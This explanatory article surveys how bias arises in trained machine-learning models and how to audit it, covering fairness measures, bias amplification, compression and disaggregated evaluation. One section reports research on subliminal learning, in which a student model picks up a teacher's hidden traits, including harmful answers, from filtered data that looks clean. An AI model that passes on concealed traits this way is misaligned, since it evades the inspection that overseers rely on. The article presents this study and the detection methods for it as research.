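# Detecting bias in the behaviour of trained machine-learning models

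## What does it mean for a bias to be in a model rather than in its data?

Machine learning builds a computer program from a set of examples, called the training set. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a mole or a loan applicant's income and debts, with a label, which is the answer the program should give. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers come close to the labels. The result is a trained model, and its answer to a new input is called a prediction. Many models first produce a score, such as a 0.7 probability that a mole is malignant, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Moving the threshold changes who gets a yes but leaves the weights the same. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, place the choice of threshold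 after training, among the steps that prepare a model for use.

Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, call the word "bias" overloaded. Statisticians use it for any method that gives a skewed picture, such as an opinion survey that reaches people only through their workplaces and so misses the unemployed. Here, bias means a systematic difference in a model's errors or outputs between groups of people or between conditions, such as day and night. The difference matters most when the groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. An audit is a structured test of a model for bias, by its maker or by an outsider.

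Under this definition, bias is a property of a model's behaviour. A model trained on unbalanced or wrongly labelled data may or may not treat anybody worse, and only testing the model can show whether it does.

### Four relations between data and behaviour

Sometimes a model copies bias from its data. Language models learn by predicting the next word in large bodies of text, and they pick up the text's stereotypes in the process. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, gave models pairs of sentences that differed in one term (Italy is full of "lazy" people, or of "diligent" ones) and checked which version the models rated as more probable. They also measured how often the paired words occurred together in samples of the training text, compared with chance. The stronger the link between the stereotyped words in the text, the more the models tended to prefer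 the stereotype. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from the 2,000th training step onward. The direction of some of this bias could therefore have been predicted by counting words in the training text.

Training can also make a model more biased than its data. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs containing the word "no" are labelled "contradiction" unusually often. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) tested four models on pairs containing "no" whose labels had been balanced, so the word no longer predicted the label. Two of the models answered "contradiction" even more often than the skewed training data would suggest, while the other two followed the data only moderately.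 When the exaggerated link is between a group and a label, researchers call this bias amplification. A later version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, summarised in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), has a separate category, "learning bias", for modelling choices that widen gaps in performance.

A different problem arises when the training set has a coverage gap, meaning that some kind of case the model will be used on is rare or missing. The model still returns an answer for such cases. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, draws about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test by Shankar and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on some pictures, such as those of bridegrooms, when they came from Pakistan or India than when they came from North America or Western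 Europe. This can happen even if every photograph in the training set is labelled correctly.

Some skews in the data never reach the model's behaviour. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-cancer classifier, approved for sale, whose training images came mostly from men. When Sies and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of men and women, they found no statistically significant gap between the sexes, though this does not rule one out. In one of Huang and Zhu's datasets, the word "above" predicted the label, but one model's answers ran opposite to this skew and two others showed hardly any trace of it.

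The clearest evidence that some bias belongs to the model comes from comparing models trained on the same data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten language models that were trained on identical text and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On one benchmark, the overall bias score varied by 3.94 percentage points across the ten models, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. A single category's score would vary more in any case, because it is based on fewer sentences than the overall score. Even so, inspecting the training text could not have revealed any differences between these models.

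A model's bias may even run opposite to the bias in its data. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, compared a model trained on hospital notes with the notes themselves and found that 21 of 32 significant differences between groups ran in opposite directions in the model and the notes. The word "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on white ones, yet the model gave it a lower probability in sentences about a Black woman than in the same sentences about a white man. Soetan concludes that the model mostly generates this bias itself. The evidence is thin, because coin tosses would produce 21 or more mismatches out of 32 about one time in eighteen, and because the word counts sort notes by the race in the patient's file, which the text of a note may not mention.

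### Coverage gaps, biased labels and the limits of counting

Suresh and Guttag give the example of an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because the problem was a coverage gap. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but his model does not improve because the labels are biased. It learned from the ratings of people who underrated women, and the new records contain the same kind of rating. The same problem arises when a label stands in for something harder to measure. For example, "arrested" is a biased label for "committed a crime" if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

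In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found that underrepresenting a disadvantaged group in training data caused less discrimination than the literature usually supposes, and that biased labels combined with proxies could do far more damage. Proxies are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it, as a postcode can for race. This finding makes sense, since a model can learn to mark a group down only if something in the input identifies the group. The researchers used five tabular and two medical imaging datasets, and altered only the training data, by controlled amounts. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group, changed a share of its favourable labels to unfavourable, and varied the strength of the proxies. However, the test data, which included crime records, may have contained biased labels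 from the start, so the experiment isolates the harm from these changes, not the total harm.

The usual first check on a dataset is to count how many members of each group it contains. This cannot reveal biased labels, because it ignores the labels. It also does not show whether the model has enough examples of each group to learn from. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfectly representative sample, which may still be too few. Equal numbers do not guarantee equal performance either. Raumanns and colleagues cite a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease that did markedly better on women than on men after training on equal numbers of brain scans from each sex. In their own experiments, which varied the mix of patients, performance gaps between the sexes mostly followed the mix, but results were most accurate for younger patients whatever the mix was.

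A model can perform worse on a group that is better represented in its training data. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), models that predicted patients' race from tissue slides were trained on more white patients than Black patients, yet recognised white patients less well. Data imbalance was long the accepted explanation for such gaps, but *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) lists their root cause as a question for future research.

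### Measures that cannot all agree

A gap can be measured in several ways. Suppose a model flags people who may have some condition. Its false positive rate is the share of people without the condition that it wrongly flags. Its false negative rate is the share of people with the condition that it misses, and its recall is the share that it catches, so the two add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Calibration concerns scores and needs no threshold. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of people who score 0.7 have the condition, and if this holds in each group separately.

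It seems that a fair model should have each of these equally for everyone. Suppose a model has 80% precision and 80% recall in each of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people have the condition, and in group B, 20 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Missed | 10 | 4 |
| Do not have the condition | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
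| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Recall | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

A healthy member of group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy member of group B. An auditor who compares precision or recall will report no bias, and one who compares false positive rates will report a large bias, though neither has made a mistake.

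Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is no accident of the numbers. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that has the condition. Then, in any group,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If two groups have the same precision (below 100%) but different base rates, their false positive rates and their recall cannot both match. One can make the false positive rates match by lowering recall in one group. To reduce group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 80%, the model would have to cut the group's recall from 80% to 20% and miss 40 of the 50 people who have the condition.

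Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about scores. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the condition. If a share p of the group has the condition, and those people score x on average while the others score y, then p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores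 can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and that the result holds however the scores are produced, including by human judgement.

So a finding of "no bias" tells readers little unless the audit names its measure and explains why it was chosen. The reason usually depends on what harm a mistake does and to whom. Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With the rates in the table and a twelve-month difference between those penalties, members of group A who would not have reoffended would serve 1.8 months more on average than those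 in the other group. If a flag leads to treatment instead of punishment, the harm comes from missed cases, so the false negative rate is the natural measure to compare.

All the error rates also depend on knowing who really has the condition, so biased labels can distort them. Chouldechova's data recorded new arrests, not new offences. She notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's latest figures. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the measured error rates may be misleading.

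### What an auditor can reach

The methods in the following sections need different degrees of access to a model. At the lowest level, the auditor has only recorded outputs. Chouldechova, for example, used the scores, race and later arrests of 6,150 defendants rated by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. From such records, an auditor can compute every measure above, but cannot find out how the tool would have scored a defendant who differed in one respect, or a kind of person absent from the records.

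Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the term black-box access for when an auditor can query the model with inputs of their choice. With white-box access, the auditor also has the weights, can see the values the model computes internally as it processes an input, and can retrain it. Grey-box access falls in between. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have to rely on queries while a company's own teams may see everything, though some companies publish at least part of their systems.

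How much the deeper levels add depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and tested how well a simulated auditor could estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Because this gap is visible in the outputs, seeing inside the classifiers reduced the estimate's error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use them.

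That assumes honest answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues object that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases. Goyal and colleagues simulated a cruder trick, in which the developer presents the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess whether this had happened, however many queries they made. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internals. The simulation used toy classifiers with five inputs each, so the figures may not carry over to large systems.

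Even access to a model's weights does not give an auditor its training data. Casper and colleagues class the data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. An auditor without the data can show that a model fails one group more often than another, but has to infer from the pattern of failures whether a coverage gap in the data is the cause.

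## How can training add a bias that inspecting the data would miss?

Training can widen a difference between groups, so an auditor who inspects only the data can miss the resulting bias. Suppose a model must predict yes or no for whether each borrower will repay a loan, and its only useful input is the borrower's group, so it cannot distinguish between members of the same group. If 60% of one group repaid, the most accurate rule is to predict yes for everyone in that group, which is right 60% of the time. Predicting yes for a random 60% of the group would match the repayment rate but be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In a second group, where 40% repaid, the most accurate rule is to predict no for everyone. Training has then turned a gap of 20 percentage points in the data into a gap of 100 points in the predictions, even though every label is correct.

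Most inputs carry some information about the individual, so the effect is usually partial. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out its size for an idealised case in which the positive and the negative examples form two overlapping bell curves, D standard deviations apart. If a share p of the examples is positive, the most accurate rule makes a positive prediction for this share of them:

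1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With p at 60%, the rule predicts positive for 62% of cases when D is 2, for 68% when D is 1, and for 80% when D is 0.5. The less a model can learn about the individual case, the more its predictions depend on the overall rate. Leino and colleagues call this kind of bias unavoidable, because any correction makes the predictions less accurate. They also found it in real data on drug consumption, where 78% of cases had the more common label and a simple classifier gave that label to about 90%.

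### Measuring bias amplification

*Men Also Like Shopping*, a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues, introduced a measure of bias amplification. According to Leino and colleagues, the person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man in the paper's photographs, and five times as likely in the model's predictions. The measure takes the pictures that the model labels "cooking", finds the share of people in them that it labels as women, and subtracts the share of women among the cooks in the training data.

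*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the 2017 measure of bias amplification can give a result with the wrong sign. Suppose 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women are cooking. The women are twice as likely to be cooking, but men make up 60% of the cooks because there are more men overall, so cooking counts as a male activity under the 2017 measure. A model that labels every woman as cooking and no man exaggerates the link between women and cooking, yet it scores −0.6, because the men's share of the predicted cooks has fallen from 60% to zero. Wang and Russakovsky found a real case of this error in a dataset with about 2.5 times as many men as women, where the measure linked ovens to men.

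Their own measure looks at each group separately:

amplification = Σ s × (share predicted − share labelled) / (number of groups × number of labels)

The sum runs over every pairing of a group with a label. "Share labelled" is the share of the group that has the label in the data, and "share predicted" is the share of the group that the model gives the label. The sign s is +1 if the label is more common in the group than in the data as a whole, and −1 otherwise.

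For example, suppose there are two groups of equal size and one label. In the data, 60% of group A and 40% of group B are positive, and the model predicts positive for 70% and 30%. Group A is above the overall rate of 50%, so s is +1 and the group contributes 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Group B is below it, so s is −1 and the group contributes −(0.30 − 0.40) = 0.10. The total of 0.20, divided by two groups and one label, gives a score of 0.10. The loan model above would score 0.40. A score of zero means the predictions are as skewed as the data, and a negative score means they are less skewed.

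The measure is "directional" because, for models that predict both the group and the label, it can also measure amplification from the label to the group. This helps identify which part of a model needs repair. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, and in the model's predictions 83% were. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model labelled too many of the people near keyboards as men, so the part that predicts gender needed repair. The part that recognises objects did not cause the increase, since it reported too few keyboards in pictures of men. Much of the amplification also came from the choice of threshold. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the model labelled the right overall number of people as men, the 2017 score fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

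A model that copies a biased dataset perfectly scores zero, so a score of zero does not mean that a model is fair. Wang and Russakovsky computed their measure for COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Chouldechova studied, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, but a large racial gap in false positive rates. Papers also define amplification differently. Soetan counts it as amplification when a model reverses the difference between groups in the data, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's measure would give such a reversal a negative score.

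### What makes amplification stronger or weaker

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built datasets in which they could set the bias exactly. They took standard collections of small pictures and randomly labelled half of the categories positive and the rest negative. They made two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, which swaps light and dark. They inverted positive pictures at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative ones at a rate of 1/2 + ε. Inversion is unrelated to the label when ε is 0 and predicts it perfectly when ε is 1/2. At 0.3, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so a model whose answer depends on it is using the group.

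Networks trained on these pictures amplified the bias at every intermediate value of ε. They did not amplify it at ε = 0, where the data had no bias, or, with pictures of clothing, at ε = 1/2, where the bias was already at its maximum. The networks generally added more bias as the data became more biased, until the bias in the data came close to that maximum.

Bias amplification was lowest in medium-capacity networks and higher in both smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to recognise, here the inversion, while a large one can learn both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to make its answers more confident. They saw the same pattern when they varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits a network's effective capacity. Accuracy was best with a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was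 lowest at 0.00052, so tuning weight decay for accuracy alone would have left avoidable bias.

As the training set grew from a tenth of its full size, amplification first rose and then fell. This is probably because networks trained on very little data had not yet learned the link between inversion and label, so they could not exaggerate it. A developer who adds examples to a very small dataset might therefore see amplification increase before it decreases.

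Amplification also changed a great deal during training. It was strongest at the start, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slowly again towards the end. Early on, the networks were accurate on pictures that fitted the usual pairing of group and label, but did badly on the exceptions. Hall and colleagues suspected this was because inversion was easier to recognise than the objects. To check, they made inversion the label and the type of object the group. The networks' predictions were then less biased than the data at first, but this difference largely disappeared later.

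They then blended two pictures into one, where one picture set the label and the other set the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group picture was faint, the networks reduced the bias, and when it dominated, they amplified it. The counts of groups and labels were the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from those counts which would happen. Developers may also be unable to measure how easily a model can recognise a group, since that can mean building a model to predict race or sex. The experiments covered only pictures with two labels and two groups, but the mechanism is plausible elsewhere. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' answers, suggests that a model may treat language typical of high-scoring students who are not English learners as a sign of proficiency.

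### Weak inputs and shared models

Amplification can arise even when exactly half of the labels are positive. The formula at the start of this section then gives no bias for the most accurate rule, so any bias must come from the training procedure. Leino and colleagues traced it to gradient descent, the standard procedure, which changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error. When examples are scarce, gradient descent gives too much weight to inputs that are only slightly informative. The excess weight on one such input hardly matters, but the excesses add up if hundreds of weak inputs favour the same label. In a simulation with one strong input for each label and 1,000 weak inputs that all favoured the positive label, the model predicted positive for about 74% of all cases, although only half were positive.

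If this explanation is right, removing weak inputs should reduce the bias without making the model less accurate. In a prostate cancer dataset, 51% of cases had the more common label, but the original model gave that label to about 98%, an excess of 47 percentage points. Removing the weak inputs cut the excess to 10 points and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. It also nearly eliminated an excess of 7.7 points in a network that judged whether celebrities were attractive. In a colon cancer dataset, however, the excess fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points. Leino and colleagues measured the excess over all cases together, so their figures cannot be used to tell which groups it would harm.

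*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines amplification by a model's errors instead of by how often it gives a label. It compares the gap in error between two groups when one model is trained on both with the gap when a separate model is trained on each. Suppose the separate models have errors of 10 and 12, a gap of 2, and the shared model has errors of 9 and 15, a gap of 6. The ratio of the gaps is 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. One group may be harder to predict than the other even with its own model, so this comparison isolates the effect of sharing a model.

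Training one model on two groups can amplify bias, meaning that the gap between the groups' errors is wider than it would be if each group had its own model. This can happen even when the groups are equally large and the data contains no misleading correlations. One study derived formulas for the expected errors of ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and of a variant that stands in for a simple neural network of adjustable size. Simulations closely matched the formulas. In these simulations, the true relation between inputs and labels differed between the groups, so a shared model had to compromise. When the data had more input features than examples, amplification peaked in models with about as many weights as examples, and larger models still amplified the gap. In models with more weights than examples, amplification generally grew with longer training or a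 weaker penalty. With fewer weights than examples, the shared model usually had the narrower gap, and longer training narrowed it further.

This result does not necessarily contradict Hall and colleagues, who found the most amplification early in training, because the two papers measure different things. The early peak in Hall's experiment also depended on a group that was easy to recognise and closely tied to the label, a condition these simulations leave out. The theory assumes linear models and roughly bell-shaped data, so it can indicate what might happen in a large network but cannot predict what will.

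Subramonian and colleagues tested one theoretical prediction on a real neural network, and it held. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then reversed 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% of those on green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but a single network trained on both colours was almost equally accurate on each, because what it learned from the cleaner red examples also applied to the green ones. Someone who inspected the data and found five times as many wrong labels on green digits would have expected a much larger gap. However, these labelling errors were random, unlike those of raters who consistently underrate women.

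### Equally accurate models with different biases

A model's accuracy on ordinary test data does not determine how it will treat each group. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such data. These models may behave very differently on other cases, and which one a developer gets depends on chance.

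D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model, differing only in their random seeds, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All the versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then used sentences in which the grammar makes the answer clear, and measured how much changing "he" to "she" altered each version's answers about people in various occupations. In every version, these shifts correlated with the real share of women in each occupation, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. A version's accuracy was not noticeably related to how much it relied on gender, so a developer who picked the most accurate version would have been choosing its gender bias more or less at random.

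The same thing can happen when the training data leaves out a type of input. The researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training set. Accuracy varied more between versions on these pictures than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of pictures did not fully explain the difference. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training set, but their calibration differed clearly on the fifth. Someone inspecting the data could have seen that the fifth type was missing, but not how any one version would perform on it.

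The evidence is weaker for skin colour. Ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions seemed to vary more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues checked this by randomly shuffling the skin types among the pictures to see how much variation small samples alone would produce. Accuracy varied more than expected in only one of the four skin types (p = 0.03), which could easily be luck given four checks. They describe the finding as exploratory.

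An audit of one trained model may not hold for the next version, even if the developer retrains it on identical data. Researchers have often ignored this variation between training runs. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers from leading conferences and found that 25 gave results without any margin of error.

### Bias added by compression

Developers often compress a model so that it will run on a phone or cost less to operate. Pruning removes many of its weights, and quantization stores each weight with less precision. Both can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

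Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The false positive rate, however, rose by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for women. These are relative increases, and the picture changes when one works out the rates themselves and includes the blond people whom the networks missed:

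| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices rare cases to preserve overall performance. The false positives fit this conclusion, but the false negatives fit it less well. Blond men are the rare case, and failing to recognise them produces false negatives, yet the false-negative rate rose by about 5 percentage points for men and nearly 8 for women. The networks also missed most blond men before any pruning, so compression made that failure only slightly worse.

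On mathematical grounds, we would expect pruning to affect groups unevenly. If pruning changes the weights by δ, a group's error changes by roughly g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ. The gradient, g, is the slope of that group's error as each weight changes, and the Hessian, H, describes how that slope changes. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) identifies differences between groups in g and H as the key causes of the uneven damage. Training flattens the slope of the average error over all cases, but a small group contributes little to that average, so its own error may still have a steep slope when training ends. Even a small change in the weights can then do that group a lot of harm.

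Later results are mixed. According to the review of earlier work in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), moderate pruning of image models need not increase bias, but heavy pruning does for some protected attributes. In language models, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping and unfair treatment but made the output less toxic. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 tests of social bias, warns that quantization can either increase or reduce bias. Testing the full-sized model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the compressed one that people will use.

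### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models have produced. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

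In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that did not fit a strict format, leaving only numbers. Then they trained a "student", a copy of the original model with no special liking for owls, on these sequences and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. They repeated this with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named their teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

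Traits also passed through computer code and through step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Students of a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give them too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

Hints that the filter missed probably don't explain how the student acquired the trait. Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints by reading many examples and by asking language models to detect the trait, but neither method worked reliably. Changing the student gave better evidence. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5, from a different developer. If the numbers had contained a hint about owls that any reader could understand, both students should have picked it up. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably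 because OpenAI had developed both from the same partly trained model.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. A rough calculation shows why. Let d be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and suppose it is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is d·JᵀJd, which equals the squared length of Jd. The input affects J, but a squared length cannot be negative, so no input can make the step move the student away from the teacher.

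The calculation works only while the two sets of weights are close together, which is why the common starting point matters. It also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many. In another experiment, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher, even though its training data included no handwritten digits and none of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

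Later work suggests that models do not always need a common starting point for a bias to pass between them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reviews studies in which biases passed between unrelated model families through filtered, more open-ended text. It also cites a study that found subliminal learning only with one resource-saving method of fine-tuning, so researchers do not yet agree on the mechanism. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that social stereotypes can also pass through training text that looks harmless.

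Statistics on the whole dataset can sometimes reveal such a bias even when nobody can see it in single examples. Jürß and Liò converted each answer in a dataset into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same question. They averaged the differences and looked for the topics closest to the result. When they had an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison, words related to the hidden bias appeared among the 20 closest topics for 97% of the datasets, while words related to any given other bias appeared 7% of the time. When they had only other models for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%.

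The method often finds only a broad category, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it cannot tell whether the dataset favours or opposes the topic. Jürß and Liò tested it on ordinary text in which a biased model had written every answer, so it may work less well on number sequences or on data with only a few biased examples. For now, the origin of a dataset may be a better warning of bias than its contents. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* suggests that safety evaluations may need to cover the origins of models and their training data as well as behaviour.

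### Cues that a model does not use

Inspecting the data can also suggest a bias that the model doesn't have, because a model may ignore a misleading pattern. Huang and Zhu call a feature of a text a cue if it predicts the right answer in a dataset without being a reason for it, like the word "no" in the sentence pairs described earlier. A word that marks a group could also be a cue. Huang and Zhu propose two tests of whether a trained model relies on a cue, both using only the model's answers.

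The accuracy test compares the model's accuracy on questions that contain the cue with its accuracy on the rest. In an ordinary test set, the cue points to the right answer about as often as it did in training, so a model that relies on the cue should be more accurate when it is present. When the cue was the word "no", two older models were 19 and 20 percentage points more accurate on questions that contained it. For BERT and RoBERTa, two more advanced models trained on the same data, the differences were only 1 and 3 points.

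A difference in accuracy does not prove that the model uses the cue, since questions with the cue may be easier for some other reason. The distribution test, which produced the earlier results on balanced pairs with "no", avoids this problem. Huang and Zhu take the questions that contain the cue and duplicate those with less common answers until the answers are balanced. A model that ignores the cue should then give each answer about equally often, unless its mistakes favour one answer for some other reason.

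The two tests can disagree. In a dataset that asks for the right ending to a short story, BERT was 11 points more accurate on endings that contained the word "threw", but on the balanced questions it showed hardly any preference for the answer that "threw" usually signals. Huang and Zhu treated BERT as not relying on the cue, which seems reasonable because only the balanced questions separate the cue from the right answer. But duplicating questions adds no new evidence, and they accepted cues that appeared as few as five times, so for a rare word either test may depend on only a few examples.

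## How are error rates compared between groups, and what explains a gap?

Because the training data cannot show how a model will treat people, auditors test the model itself and report its performance separately for each group or condition, which is called disaggregated evaluation. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. For example, a model with an error rate of 5% may be wrong in 2% of cases from nine tenths of its users and 32% of cases from the remaining tenth.

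### The steps of a disaggregated evaluation

The auditor first chooses the groups and the measure, preferably before seeing any results, because someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a choice that shows a large gap, or one that shows none. It also helps to compare groups defined by combinations of attributes, because a test that separately compares women with men and people with darker skin with people with lighter skin may miss a failure that affects only darker-skinned women.

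With more than two groups, the auditor also needs a way to summarise how much the error rates differ. Suppose program A has error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 16 per 100,000 in four groups, and program B has rates of 1, 1, 25 and 25. B's worst rate is 25 times its best, compared with 16 times for A, so B seems more unequal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition programs, also uses a measure that divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, which for four groups is the fourth root of their product (NIST, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*). On this measure A scores 8 and B scores 5, so A seems more unequal. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in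 these systems.

An auditor collects test cases that the model did not see in training, each with the right answer and the person's group, then computes each group's error rate with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Suppose a model makes 20 errors on 400 cases from one group and 10 errors on 100 cases from another. The error rates are 5% (95% interval about 3% to 8%) and 10% (about 6% to 17%). If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. By convention, a result is statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%, so this gap is not significant even though one error rate is double the other.

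Finally, the auditor has to allow for the number of comparisons. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level on a model with no bias has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value of 0.25% or less. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real gaps harder to detect.

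### Gender Shades and the vendors' response

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made this kind of testing widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. Existing test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted the portraits by gender and skin tone. The programs' overall error rates were 6% to 12%, but the rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

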